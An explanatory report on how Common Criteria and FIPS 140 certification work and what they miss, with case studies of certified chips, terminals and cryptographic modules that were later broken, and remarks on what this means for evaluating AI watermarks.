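In a vulnerability analysis against the US profiles, the evaluator searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, works out which ones might apply to the product, and tests those. The tests assume an attacker with only "basic" attack potential, a rating of time, skill, knowledge and equipment. This is much less than the weeks of work by skilled attackers that a buyer may imagine. It is also the part of the subject furthest from Patel's own laboratory work, but the official methodology supports the description.

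The Common Criteria methodology has five levels of vulnerability analysis. At the lowest two, evaluators need not know about attacks that appear only in particular conference papers or detailed university research. That would be a serious gap in a test of watermarks, since researchers often publish new attacks in such work first. From the third level up, evaluators must search this literature.

A search by name can also miss flaws in components the evaluator doesn't know about, such as an old encryption library inside the product. The 2022 methodology calls for a list of third-party components, but only at the second level and above. A product can still pass if the evaluator finds a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The evaluator records the flaw as a "residual vulnerability" in the unpublished technical report.

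To decide whether an attack counts, the evaluator adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
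| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A higher total means a more demanding attack. If the attack succeeds, the total determines which levels of vulnerability analysis the product fails.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
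| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

The methodology describes an example terminal that asks for a numeric code. The shortest codes have four digits, all different, and may not be a sequence such as 3456. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to choose four different digits in order, and removing the 14 rising and falling sequences leaves 5,026 codes. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. Finding the code takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

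A layman could do this with standard equipment and public knowledge, so those three factors score 0. Time and easy access score 1 each, for a total of 2. (The methodology gives a total of 1, apparently by mistake.) Either total is far below 10, so the terminal fails at every level.

A harder attack might require an expert (6), a month (4), specialised equipment (4), restricted design documents (3) and moderate access (4). These scores add up to 21, so a product vulnerable to this attack would fail only at level 5.

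To score an attack, evaluators have to state what kind of attacker they assume, which the AI laws mostly don't do. But the methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets schemes adjust them. Scores can also fall without any change to the product. If somebody publishes a tool that lets a layman carry out the expert's attack in an afternoon with an ordinary computer, the total could drop from 21 to almost nothing.

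Scoring also works only for attacks that somebody has thought of. Patel notes that the methodology can require evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but it cannot provide a procedure for finding an unknown flaw. How thoroughly evaluators search depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and they work at a laboratory that the vendor chose.

### From assurance levels to exact conformance

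Vendors seeking an assurance level had a lot of freedom to choose what to have evaluated. *EAL Certification is Dead*, an article by the security vendor Forum Systems, says that companies typically kept the scope of the evaluation narrow to speed it up, then advertised the high level they had earned.

Using a protection profile didn't always help. Anderson's chapter compares three profiles that all called for EAL4+, a slightly strengthened level 4, so a buyer could not have told them apart by level alone. One, for smart cards, focused on keeping chip designs secret, although most real attacks didn't require knowing the design. Another, for cash machines, missed many well-known problems. The third, for German health workers' cards, covered the likely attacks in detail.

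The US replaced the levels with an approach called "exact conformance". A security target must now contain exactly the requirements in its protection profile, apart from options that the profile offers. The Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, set out the approach for international use, and the main standard adopted it in 2022. According to Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, an article by a certification consultancy, NIAP also made the change to get quicker and cheaper evaluations, so that more vendors would seek them.

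The change made certificates within a category easier to compare and stopped vendors from dropping inconvenient requirements from the profile. But buyers can no longer ask for a deeper examination, and a company with an unusually strong product can't use the certificate to prove it. Patel advises companies to pay separately for deeper adversarial testing if they expect capable attackers. Many other countries still use assurance levels, which allow deeper examination but make products harder to compare.

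Under exact conformance, vendors could also still choose a profile that covered only some of a product's uses, as the Ivanti evaluation showed. Since NIAP tightened its rules in February 2025, evaluations must include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". In an example from atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, a vendor has to explain why an evaluation leaves out its product's wireless networking. The new rule should prevent the most misleading omissions, but testing of the features that are included can still be uneven.

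### What a pass tells the buyer

At the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly, how far it searched for vulnerabilities and which settings its results apply to. Patel complains that the certificate shows only that the product was certified. The public documents contain some of the detail, but buyers rarely open them. The DoD Office of Inspector General found the same problem with NIAP's list of certified products, which did not clearly show which features the laboratories had tested. Patel would like certificates to include details that a computer could check, but isn't sure buyers would use them.

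Defenders reply that critics expect the certificate to guarantee more than it was meant to. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a 2004 blog post, complains that people misunderstand and often overstate what an assurance level means. The Common Criteria documents warn that an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the properties evaluated and the methods used.

The tests also give good evidence about the faults they are designed to catch. If a security target lists twelve encryption methods and the product offers nine, the evaluator will notice. The tests catch a device that accepts an outdated protocol it claims to reject. Given an honest list of components, the vulnerability search reliably finds known flaws in them. Because the tests are public, vendors can run them first and fix what they find, as Patel recommends.

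This argument defends the tests well but is less convincing as a defence of how governments use them. US agencies have to buy from NIAP's list for national security systems, so the certificate works as permission to sell, despite its caveats. A pass also provides little evidence about attacks the tests leave out.

Machine learning makes those omissions more serious. A conventional security claim can be a list of protocols or key sizes, and the evaluator can check each entry. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has learned its behaviour from data, so nobody can write out everything it should do. Its version changes whenever its weights (the numbers it learned in training) change, and people learn by experiment how it typically fails, for example on inputs designed to fool it. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for such a component should contain. A laboratory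 could check each ordinary operation in the European watermark code, such as compression or cropping, but not everything a determined attacker might try.

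## Common Criteria products that were certified and later broken

Researchers have broken several products that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or were sold as if they had. These cases show how a weak product gets through, and one is enough to prove that a high grade does not rule out a serious flaw. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers usually report only the products they break, and outsiders rarely hear about flaws that evaluators caught before a product went on sale. A scheme that caught 99 flaws out of 100 could still produce the list below, so a failure rate has to come from counts across all certificates.

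The last column of the table is a judgement from the evidence discussed below.

| Case | Product | Time before publication | What the attack needed | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN terminals (2008) | Card terminals in British shops | Unknown | A paperclip and a couple of hundred pounds' worth of recording equipment | Shallow testing, or a requirement no cheap terminal could meet |
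| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips that generate RSA keys | At least 5 years | Up to $76 or about $40,000 of computing per key, depending on key length | Shallow testing and a new attack |
| TPM-Fail (2020) | STMicroelectronics security chip for computers | Unknown | Timing fewer than 40,000 signatures | Shallow testing |
| Minerva (2020) | Smartcard chip | Unknown | Timing about 2,100 signatures | Probably shallow testing |
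| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips that sign with elliptic curves | 14 years | A few minutes with the device and about €10,000 of equipment | A new attack, and evaluations that shared methods |

### The payment terminal and the paperclip

When a British shopper paid by card in 2008, the card sent its details to the shop's terminal, and the terminal sent the PIN to the card for checking. Neither message was encrypted. A criminal who recorded both could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash with it, so the terminal had to stop anyone from tapping the connection.

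*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes attacks on two of the most widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which the researchers bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. A terminal met Visa's criteria if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a device to steal PINs cost that much, took more than ten hours or set off an alarm. The researchers tapped the Ingenico with a bent paperclip and the Dione with a needle, and with practice either attack took minutes. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the alarm. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by the same researchers, adds that recording and analysing the data took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment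 and some experience of digital design.

Most of the individual defences worked. Both terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but left the line carrying the customer's PIN exposed. The protection profile for the Ingenico explicitly required resistance to PIN-tapping devices, so narrow scoping does not explain this failure. An academic survey done mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico engineers, had already described this class of weakness.

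That points to shallow testing, but Drimer and colleagues also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent another attack, which they described but had not built. It would put a thin circuit inside the card slot and bypass every tamper sensor. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal on the market, and buyers could learn nothing from a pass. The banks could have avoided the problem by issuing cards that supported PIN encryption, but these cost perhaps $1 more each, across 70 million accounts.

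### "Evaluated" but not "certified"

The Ingenico terminal had also passed what the banks called a Common Criteria evaluation, but no government scheme had reviewed the laboratory's work and certified the product. Instead, APACS, the British banks' trade association, approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, did not know about the device.

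GCHQ told the researchers that it did not mind anyone calling a product "Common Criteria evaluated" and would object only to a false claim that it was "certified", though few customers could have known the difference. Murdoch and colleagues report that vendors claimed certification despite the banks' choice of words, and one of the researchers saw expert witnesses for the banking industry in a court case rely on a terminal being "certified".

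APACS also refused to say which country had licensed the laboratory, so nobody could tell which government should discipline it. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods, and kept the terminals in use. But according to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico model before the paper appeared. In two court cases at the time, prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure sums with tampered terminals.

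The official scheme never reviewed the terminal, so this case is weak evidence against the scheme. It is better evidence of what a licensed laboratory may let through when no scheme checks its work and nobody can read its report. Customers are in much the same position when a company advertises an AI system as "red-teamed" but keeps the report private.

### ROCA: weak keys from a certified chip

The remaining cases involve chips that did hold certificates. An RSA key, used to sign documents and decrypt messages, is built from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a software library on Infineon's chips chose primes from far too small a pool. For the shortest keys studied, each prime was 256 bits long but contained only 99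 bits of randomness. The designers most likely wanted to generate keys faster on slow chips.

An attacker needed only the public key and no physical access to the device. On rented computers, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000; the expected cost was half as much. The 2,048-bit figure is extrapolated from the time one step took. Among about 130,000 randomly chosen Estonian citizens, 55% had an identity card with a vulnerable key. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, some of them certified at EAL5+.

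This was probably partly a failure of testing and partly a new kind of attack. The researchers first noticed odd statistical properties in keys from these chips by collecting a large number of them, without seeing any source code. A laboratory could have done the same. Developing a practical attack took new mathematics, but a careful evaluator might have objected to the missing randomness without knowing how to exploit it.

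Nemec and colleagues state that Infineon supplied its library only as compiled code, even for certification. If so, the evaluators had a harder job than one would expect at this certification level, but they still had the keys the library generated.

### TPM-Fail and Minerva: secrets in the timing

Chips can also leak secrets through how long their calculations take. ECDSA, a common method of signing data, uses a fresh secret number for every signature. Anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent signing key, and even a small hint about each number is enough if the attacker collects hints from many signatures. Cryptographers had known about timing attacks since the 1990s.

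In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long signing took on trusted platform modules (TPMs), the components that protect a computer's keys. They report that signing time on an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+ depended on a secret number used in signing, and that they extracted the chip's signing key after fewer than 40,000 observations. They extracted the key from Intel's firmware TPM after about 1,300 observations, in under two minutes.

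This is the clearest case of shallow testing. The protection profile explicitly covered timing leaks, and the type of attack was old. The researchers treated the chip as a black box and timed its responses, which any laboratory can do.

A team that included researchers from the university that discovered ROCA found a similar flaw, Minerva, in a certified smartcard chip. Signing took slightly less time when the secret number used in each signature was shorter, and about 2,100 signatures were enough to recover the key. The team found the same mistake in several ordinary software libraries, so the chip's evaluation had not made it any safer than those libraries in this respect.

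### EUCLEAK: a flaw at the highest level

EUCLEAK is harder than these cases to attribute to shallow evaluation. It concerns secure elements, the small chips that keep keys secret in bank cards, passports and login tokens even when a thief has the device. Most of the affected chips had passed vulnerability analysis at level 5, the highest level, and the TPMs among them had passed at level 4.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted the signing key from a YubiKey, a login token with an Infineon chip. The time taken by one step of Infineon's signing code varied with a secret number, and a probe held just above the chip could pick up the variation. Infineon had disguised the number with a random mask, but the mask was too short. An attacker needs to open the device and record it for a few minutes. Calculating the key then took Roche about a day, but would take less than an hour with better software.

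The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 more for the YubiKey itself, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The risk to ordinary users is smaller than this may suggest, because a thief must get hold of the token and repeat the recording for every account. A remote fraudster can't do this, so Roche advises people to keep using a vulnerable token rather than go without one.

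The flaw had been in Infineon's library for at least 14 years. To Roche's knowledge, nobody had previously attacked this form of the calculation by measuring a chip, and an earlier academic paper had described it as safe because no attack was known. This makes it more understandable that the evaluators missed the flaw. But Roche noticed early on that the time the step took varied, and was surprised to see this in such a sensitive operation.

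It is not obvious that the laboratories broke their own rules. Roche's project lasted two years, with long pauses. Under the general Common Criteria points table, more than six months of work by an expert scores 25 points, which puts an attack beyond even the highest level. Smartcard evaluators use their own version of the table, however, which scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it. Roche also spent much of the project working out what Infineon's code did. According to Roche, laboratories can read the source code during an evaluation, so they should have needed much less time. (This does not fit easily with what Nemec and colleagues wrote about the RSA part of the library, and practice may have differed between evaluations.)

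After ROCA in 2017, the laboratories also had good reason to examine the rest of Infineon's library more closely, yet the EUCLEAK flaw survived another seven years of evaluations. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the announcement of ROCA by the university laboratory that helped find it, suggested elliptic-curve keys as an alternative to RSA on affected devices. CRoCS had found nothing wrong with how the chips generated such keys, but the EUCLEAK flaw was in how the chips used them to sign.

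### Were 80 evaluations 80 separate searches?

Between 2010 and 2024, the vulnerable chips and library went through about 80 certification evaluations. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it is:

0.9^80 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

That probability is about 1 in 4,600, so the result is more likely to be because the evaluations were not independent than because of bad luck. Roche's count covers 19 chip models in four families, and two closely related models account for seven of the certificates. The next table keeps the 10% chance but varies the number of independent searches.

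| Separate searches | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| 80 (one per evaluation) | 0.02% |
| 19 (one per chip model) | 14% |
| 4 (one per chip family) | 66% |
| 1 | 90% |

The true number was probably low. Common Criteria rules let a laboratory reuse earlier results for parts of a product that have not changed, which saves money and is usually sensible. Smartcard evaluators also work from the same list of attacks and read the same research. If researchers consider a calculation safe, a second laboratory will probably skip it for the same reason the first did.

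The 10% figure is hypothetical, and a much lower one could also explain why all 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had a 0.9% chance of finding it, and the evaluations were independent, all 80 would miss it about half the time. But passing one evaluation would then be almost no evidence that a product lacked this kind of flaw.

There is also a selection effect, since we know about EUCLEAK only because it survived. Among many thousands of flaws, one or two might get past 80 independent searches by chance, but a single cryptographic library is unlikely to have contained that many because its makers deliberately keep it small.

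A product's fifth certificate is therefore mostly evidence about whatever changed after the fourth.

### How schemes respond to attack drift

EUCLEAK described this method of copying a YubiKey in September 2024, so attackers no longer have to discover it themselves. Certification schemes have several ways of dealing with attacks that become easier after a product is certified, and EUCLEAK shows some of their limits.

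The smartcard industry has the most developed response to new attacks. In Europe, laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies maintain a shared catalogue of attacks on smartcards, with guidance on scoring them, and update it as new attacks appear. A chip submitted for recertification may therefore face a harder test than it did the first time. This is an improvement on a fixed list, though the catalogue can contain only attacks that somebody has found and shared.

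Certificates can also expire. Under the EUCC, the European Union's version of the Common Criteria scheme, they normally last no more than five years. Expiry forces a new review, but its date does not depend on when attackers make progress. Murdoch and colleagues note that by the time a payment terminal's certificate expires, the vendor has probably stopped selling that terminal.

Since February 2025, the EUCC has required certificate holders to watch for new vulnerabilities between evaluations, analyse whether an attacker could exploit them in the certified product, and report serious ones to the body that issued the certificate, which can suspend or withdraw it. These duties address the problem more directly than an expiry date does, but they came too late for EUCLEAK and help only after somebody has found a flaw.

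Drimer and colleagues proposed a compulsory reward for anyone who broke a certified product that the public is forced to rely on, to encourage people to look for vulnerabilities. They suggested $10,000 per vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The EAL4 reward would have been several times the cost of Roche's equipment for EUCLEAK.

Germany's certification scheme did react to EUCLEAK. Roche told Infineon and the German and French certification bodies about the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software. In heise online's news report on the recertification, *EUCLEAK*, a BSI spokesperson said that the analysis of other products was still under way and that manufacturers would tell their own customers about updates where necessary.

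These new certificates are probably good evidence that the chips resist this attack, since the laboratories now knew what to look for. But nobody outside the certification system has confirmed it. Infineon offered Roche a patched TPM to examine, and Roche declined because checking it without the source code would have been too difficult.

Recertification also does little for devices that people already own. Most secure elements cannot receive a new cryptographic library after they leave the factory. Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot install it. Roche (2025) listed corrected versions of Infineon's library for the three newer chip families and the TPMs in *EUCLEAK*, a conference talk given that March. Roche knew of no corrected version for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip and accounts for more than half of the certificates.

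## What FIPS 140 validation missed in cryptographic products

Common Criteria evaluators have to look for vulnerabilities, even if the search is sometimes shallow. The US cryptography standard, FIPS 140, relies more on checks with a definite right answer. A lenient laboratory has little room to pass a product that fails these checks, but a product can pass them all and still be easy to attack.

Validation applies to a cryptographic module, the part of a product that encrypts, signs and handles keys. It can be a chip, a circuit board or a software library. The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, as under the Common Criteria. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme issues the certificate. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an overview the agency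 keeps updated, reports more than 5,000 validated modules since the programme began.

### What the laboratory checks

The core of the programme is the known-answer test. NIST provides inputs, such as a key and a message, and the module's outputs must match the correct ones exactly. Most programming mistakes in an encryption algorithm change nearly every output, so they show up at once. More generally, if a mistake affects a fraction f of all inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is:

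(1 − f)^n

A mistake that affects 1% of inputs has about a 0.004% chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests, while one that affects one input in a million has a 99.9% chance. An attacker who has studied the code can submit the rare input directly, so these tests are much better at catching accidents than at predicting what an attacker could do.

The laboratory also needs design documents, source code to review, and a description and samples of the module's source of randomness, according to a conference talk by Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. A key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to make it. The module must be able to erase its keys and must test itself whenever it powers up. Above level 1, the laboratory also checks that hardware is physically protected against tampering.

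Apart from the physical tests, few of these checks involve anyone trying to steal a key. They establish that the module uses approved algorithms, implements them correctly and has the required features. They also cover nothing outside the module's boundary. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026), an article on a personal website, points out that nobody examines the application that calls the module or the staff who hold its access cards.

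### The IBM 4758: certified hardware, uncertified software

Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that plugged into a computer, to protect their most sensitive keys. It was the first product to reach level 4. Its physical defenses included several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

Researchers extracted keys by attacking the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys inside the device. IBM had designed the CCA so that no single employee could learn the most important keys, but the FIPS 140 validation did not cover the CCA.

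The flaw let an insider obtain 112-bit keys encrypted under a key whose two 56-bit halves could be guessed separately. Guessing the halves separately takes at most 2 × 2^56 attempts (about 1.4 × 10^17), compared with up to 2^112 (about 5 × 10^33) for guessing them together. Murdoch and colleagues report that the search took two days in 2001.

The certificate did not cover the software that enforced the rules banks cared about, so this attack does not show that the laboratory misjudged the hardware. Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers did not know the software was excluded, and that IBM made little effort to tell them. Ware had warned in 1970 about running uncertified components inside systems that handle sensitive information.

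IBM may since have closed this gap. NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November 2026 includes an "IBM 4770-001 CCA Hardware Security Module", and the name suggests that IBM now submits the software along with the hardware. Known-answer tests would still be a poor way to find this kind of flaw, because the device could carry out each command correctly and still reveal a key when someone combined the commands in an unexpected way.

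### DUHK: a fixed key in the public paperwork

The DUHK attack (short for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys") exploited a flaw inside the cryptographic boundary, one that some vendors had all but disclosed. *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) studied a random number generator called X9.31. US standards approved versions of it from 1992 until January 2016.

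The generator makes each number by encrypting the current time and its own internal state, always with the same key. Someone who knows the key and sees some of the output only has to guess the device's clock readings to work out the other numbers. If the clock counts in microseconds and the attacker knows the time to within a second, each reading has about a million possible values. Cryptographers pointed out in 1998 that the key must stay secret, but NIST's description of the generator did not include a method for creating one.

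To get a certificate, a vendor must publish a security policy explaining how its module handles keys. Cohney and colleagues read the policies of 288 vendors whose products used this generator. Of these vendors, 127 did not explain where the key came from, and 149 described methods that the researchers considered safe. The remaining 12, with 40 product lines between them, described a key that stayed the same for the life of the device. One policy described the key as "Hard-coded in the module".

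The researchers could examine the software of only one of the 12, version 4 of Fortinet's FortiOS. Its key was an example that NIST had published for testing the generator. With that key, the researchers could decrypt a VPN connection within seconds from recorded traffic alone. Their internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices. Fortinet confirmed the flaw in versions 4.3.0 to 4.3.18.

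The evidence against the other 11 vendors is weaker. BeCrypt replied that its fixed key was only for self-tests. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its policy but could not find the source code to check. Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would have trouble reaching it.

A known-answer test could not have caught the FortiOS flaw because the test supplies the key, and the generator produced the right numbers for any key it was given. Attacking the device from outside would not have helped either, since the output looked random to anyone without the key. The testers needed to read the documents and the code. Cohney and colleagues think the laboratories should have noticed what the policies disclosed. NIST told the researchers that the laboratories had a conflict of interest because vendors pay them, and also mentioned staff skill and workload.

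DUHK is some evidence of laboratory capture, but not clear evidence, because the standard did not forbid a fixed key. Even a strict laboratory might have struggled to justify failing these products. NIST's planned remedy was to automate the testing. According to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, that project has produced one final report and a draft of another. Automation should reduce the workload and leave less room for favouritism, but it would not have caught the fixed keys unless somebody had first added a rule against them.

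Outsiders could find the flaw because the programme requires vendors to publish their security policies. The European watermark code leaves the equivalent documents with companies and regulators, so independent researchers could not study AI watermarks in the same way.

### The YubiKey that compliance made weaker

Yubico sold a FIPS series of its login tokens alongside the ordinary ones. NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) shows that the FIPS tokens passed level 2 validation in June 2018. The following March, Yubico found that the FIPS tokens were less secure than its ordinary ones.

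Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) traces the problem to the self-tests that its FIPS tokens ran at power-up, as the standard required. These tests left predictable data in the memory where the token kept its random numbers, and the token's first operations used that data. Yubico's other products did not have the problem.

The severity depended on what the token was used for just after power-up. A new RSA key could contain up to 80 predictable bits out of at least 2,048, but Yubico did not think this would let anyone break the key. ECDSA signatures were more vulnerable because up to 80 of the 256 bits in each signature's secret number could be predictable. Four such signatures could reveal up to 320 bits of information, in principle more than enough to determine a 256-bit signing key. But the token had to produce each signature soon after a power-up, and an attacker targeting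 website logins would also have needed the user's password and a way to read encrypted traffic. Yubico knew of no attacks.

The standard required the self-tests, but leaving their data behind was Yubico's mistake. But the company would not have made that mistake if it had skipped validation. The random number generator had its own algorithm certificate and worked properly. The bad data came from another part of the module, so a laboratory that tested only the generator would not have seen it.

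### Patches, queues and expired certificates

Yubico corrected the firmware and began shipping new tokens on 30 April 2019, but the corrected version needed its own validation. The June advisory describes the old firmware's certificate as revoked and the new firmware's validation as still in progress. Customers who had to use validated tokens could not properly use either version.

As under the Common Criteria, any security patch can create a conflict between fixing a product and keeping it validated. Under the security policy for one Fortinet product, for instance, any firmware version not listed on the certificate is out of scope. NIST regards non-validated cryptography as providing no protection. A product with a known vulnerability can therefore officially count as protected while the patched version does not, until NIST revokes the old certificate or validates the new version.

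Customers can also run a validated product outside its validated configuration. The 808bits article reports that a sales engineer at a large maker of key-protection hardware said over 90% of customers who bought the FIPS version ran it with FIPS mode switched off. This is one sales engineer's estimate, but it suggests that some buyers want the certificate more than the configuration it covers.

Long queues have made the conflict worse. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, in the roughly two years before February 2024. The programme then began offering provisional validations. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven validations in August and September, and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

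Some modules spent most of their time on NIST's list waiting for a reviewer. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module on sec-certs, a website that tracks certifications, shows at least 377 days on the list, including 329 before the review began. For an Intel module, sec-certs shows 341 days, including 250 before the review.

The wait for a reviewer now looks much shorter. On 30 November 2026, NIST had 181 modules in process, and only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of the 13 had started waiting within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST may not be causing that delay, because it doesn't start a review until the laboratory pays a fee.

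The review itself can still take months. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the vendor SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May. At the end of November, NIST still listed the module as going through reviewers' comments.

On 21 September 2026, NIST moved the remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to its Historical List (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The products kept working, but NIST says federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, according to Allison in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*.

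The products were no weaker on 22 September than on 20 September, so their new status is not evidence of a flaw. Expiry dates can still help retire old technology. Newer random number generators were first certified in 2008, yet 47% of the generator certificates issued from then until 2016 were for X9.31 and a related older family.

### When the approved algorithm is the problem

FIPS 140 tests assume that the approved algorithms are sound, but Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised, was not. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. By 2007, cryptographers had noticed that whoever chose the points could keep a secret number linking them and use it, with about 32 bytes of output, to predict everything the generator produced next.

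In 2013, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had subverted the standard. Cohney and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify this, and the original document naming Dual EC has never been published. NIST removed the algorithm from its standards. If the allegation is true, a known-answer test would have confirmed that each product implemented the backdoor correctly.

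Somebody did exploit the design in VPN software made by the network company Juniper. In 2015, Juniper revealed that the software contained malicious values for Dual EC, which probably let an unknown attacker decrypt customers' connections. It is less clear what this shows about validation. A 2012 security policy shows that one of Juniper's firewalls had a certificate for X9.31, and Cohney and colleagues cite that policy as an example of safe key generation. But Juniper had replaced X9.31 with Dual EC in this line of software, so the certificate may have covered a generator that the firewall no longer relied on.

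An algorithm can also be weak by accident. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. In its notice, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces in part, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use".

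Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

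No implementation test would reveal a weakness of this kind, because even a flawless implementation of an affected algorithm has the weakness and still passes. Since the algorithms remain secret, outsiders cannot yet tell which certificates are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish which algorithms the companies found weaknesses in.

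Confidence in an algorithm comes mainly from public attempts to break it, often over decades, by cryptographers whom no vendor chose. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Even the cryptographers' attempts had not publicly revealed these weaknesses. AI watermarks are much newer, so surviving the attacks published so far should earn them less confidence.

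Validation also slows the replacement of weak algorithms. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of two main post-quantum algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, released both in April 2025 but received its certificate about 19 months later. Browsers already use post-quantum methods, while organisations that must use validated products may have to wait for their suppliers.

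### The case for the programme

These cases, like the list of broken Common Criteria products, leave out the mistakes that laboratories caught before sale. Buyers who insist on approved algorithms also avoid products with secret, homemade encryption. The 808bits article criticises the programme but says it "killed off a generation of snake-oil crypto" and that validation is a sensible minimum for buyers.

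It is harder to say how large this benefit is, because NIST's overview of the programme gives the number of modules validated but not the number of errors that laboratories found first. The queue offers a little evidence that the reviews are more than a formality. Of the 172 modules that NIST listed individually on 30 November, 71 were at the stage where the laboratory or NIST resolves reviewers' comments. The list does not show whether a comment concerns a serious flaw or a missing sentence in a manual.

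## Statistics on certified products and their vulnerabilities

Many flaws that laboratories miss eventually appear in a public database, and researchers can compare those entries with the lists of certified products. Patel calls such studies "the right instrument for rates".

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) carried out the most complete study of vulnerabilities in certified products, *sec-certs*. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website, then wrote a program to find the same products in the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST maintains.

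### Matching products to vulnerabilities

Each entry in the database describes a publicly known vulnerability and lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. The program accepted a match if the vendor and main version number were the same and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, and 89% were correct.

That figure measures how often the program's matches were right, but not how many matches it missed. The program found a product entry for only 684 certificates, or 13%. The other products may have no reported vulnerabilities, or the database may list them under another name.

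Few smartcard vulnerabilities appear in the database because manufacturers mostly report them in other ways. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct ones, including ROCA, and left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis.

### How many certified products had known vulnerabilities

The program matched at least one vulnerability to 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%). These percentages are probably too low because the totals include smartcards. Without them, the overall rate would be about 10%. Among the 684 certificates with a product entry in the database, more than half had a known vulnerability. That figure is probably too high, since a product may be listed only because somebody reported a flaw in it. The study therefore doesn't provide a single failure rate for certified products.

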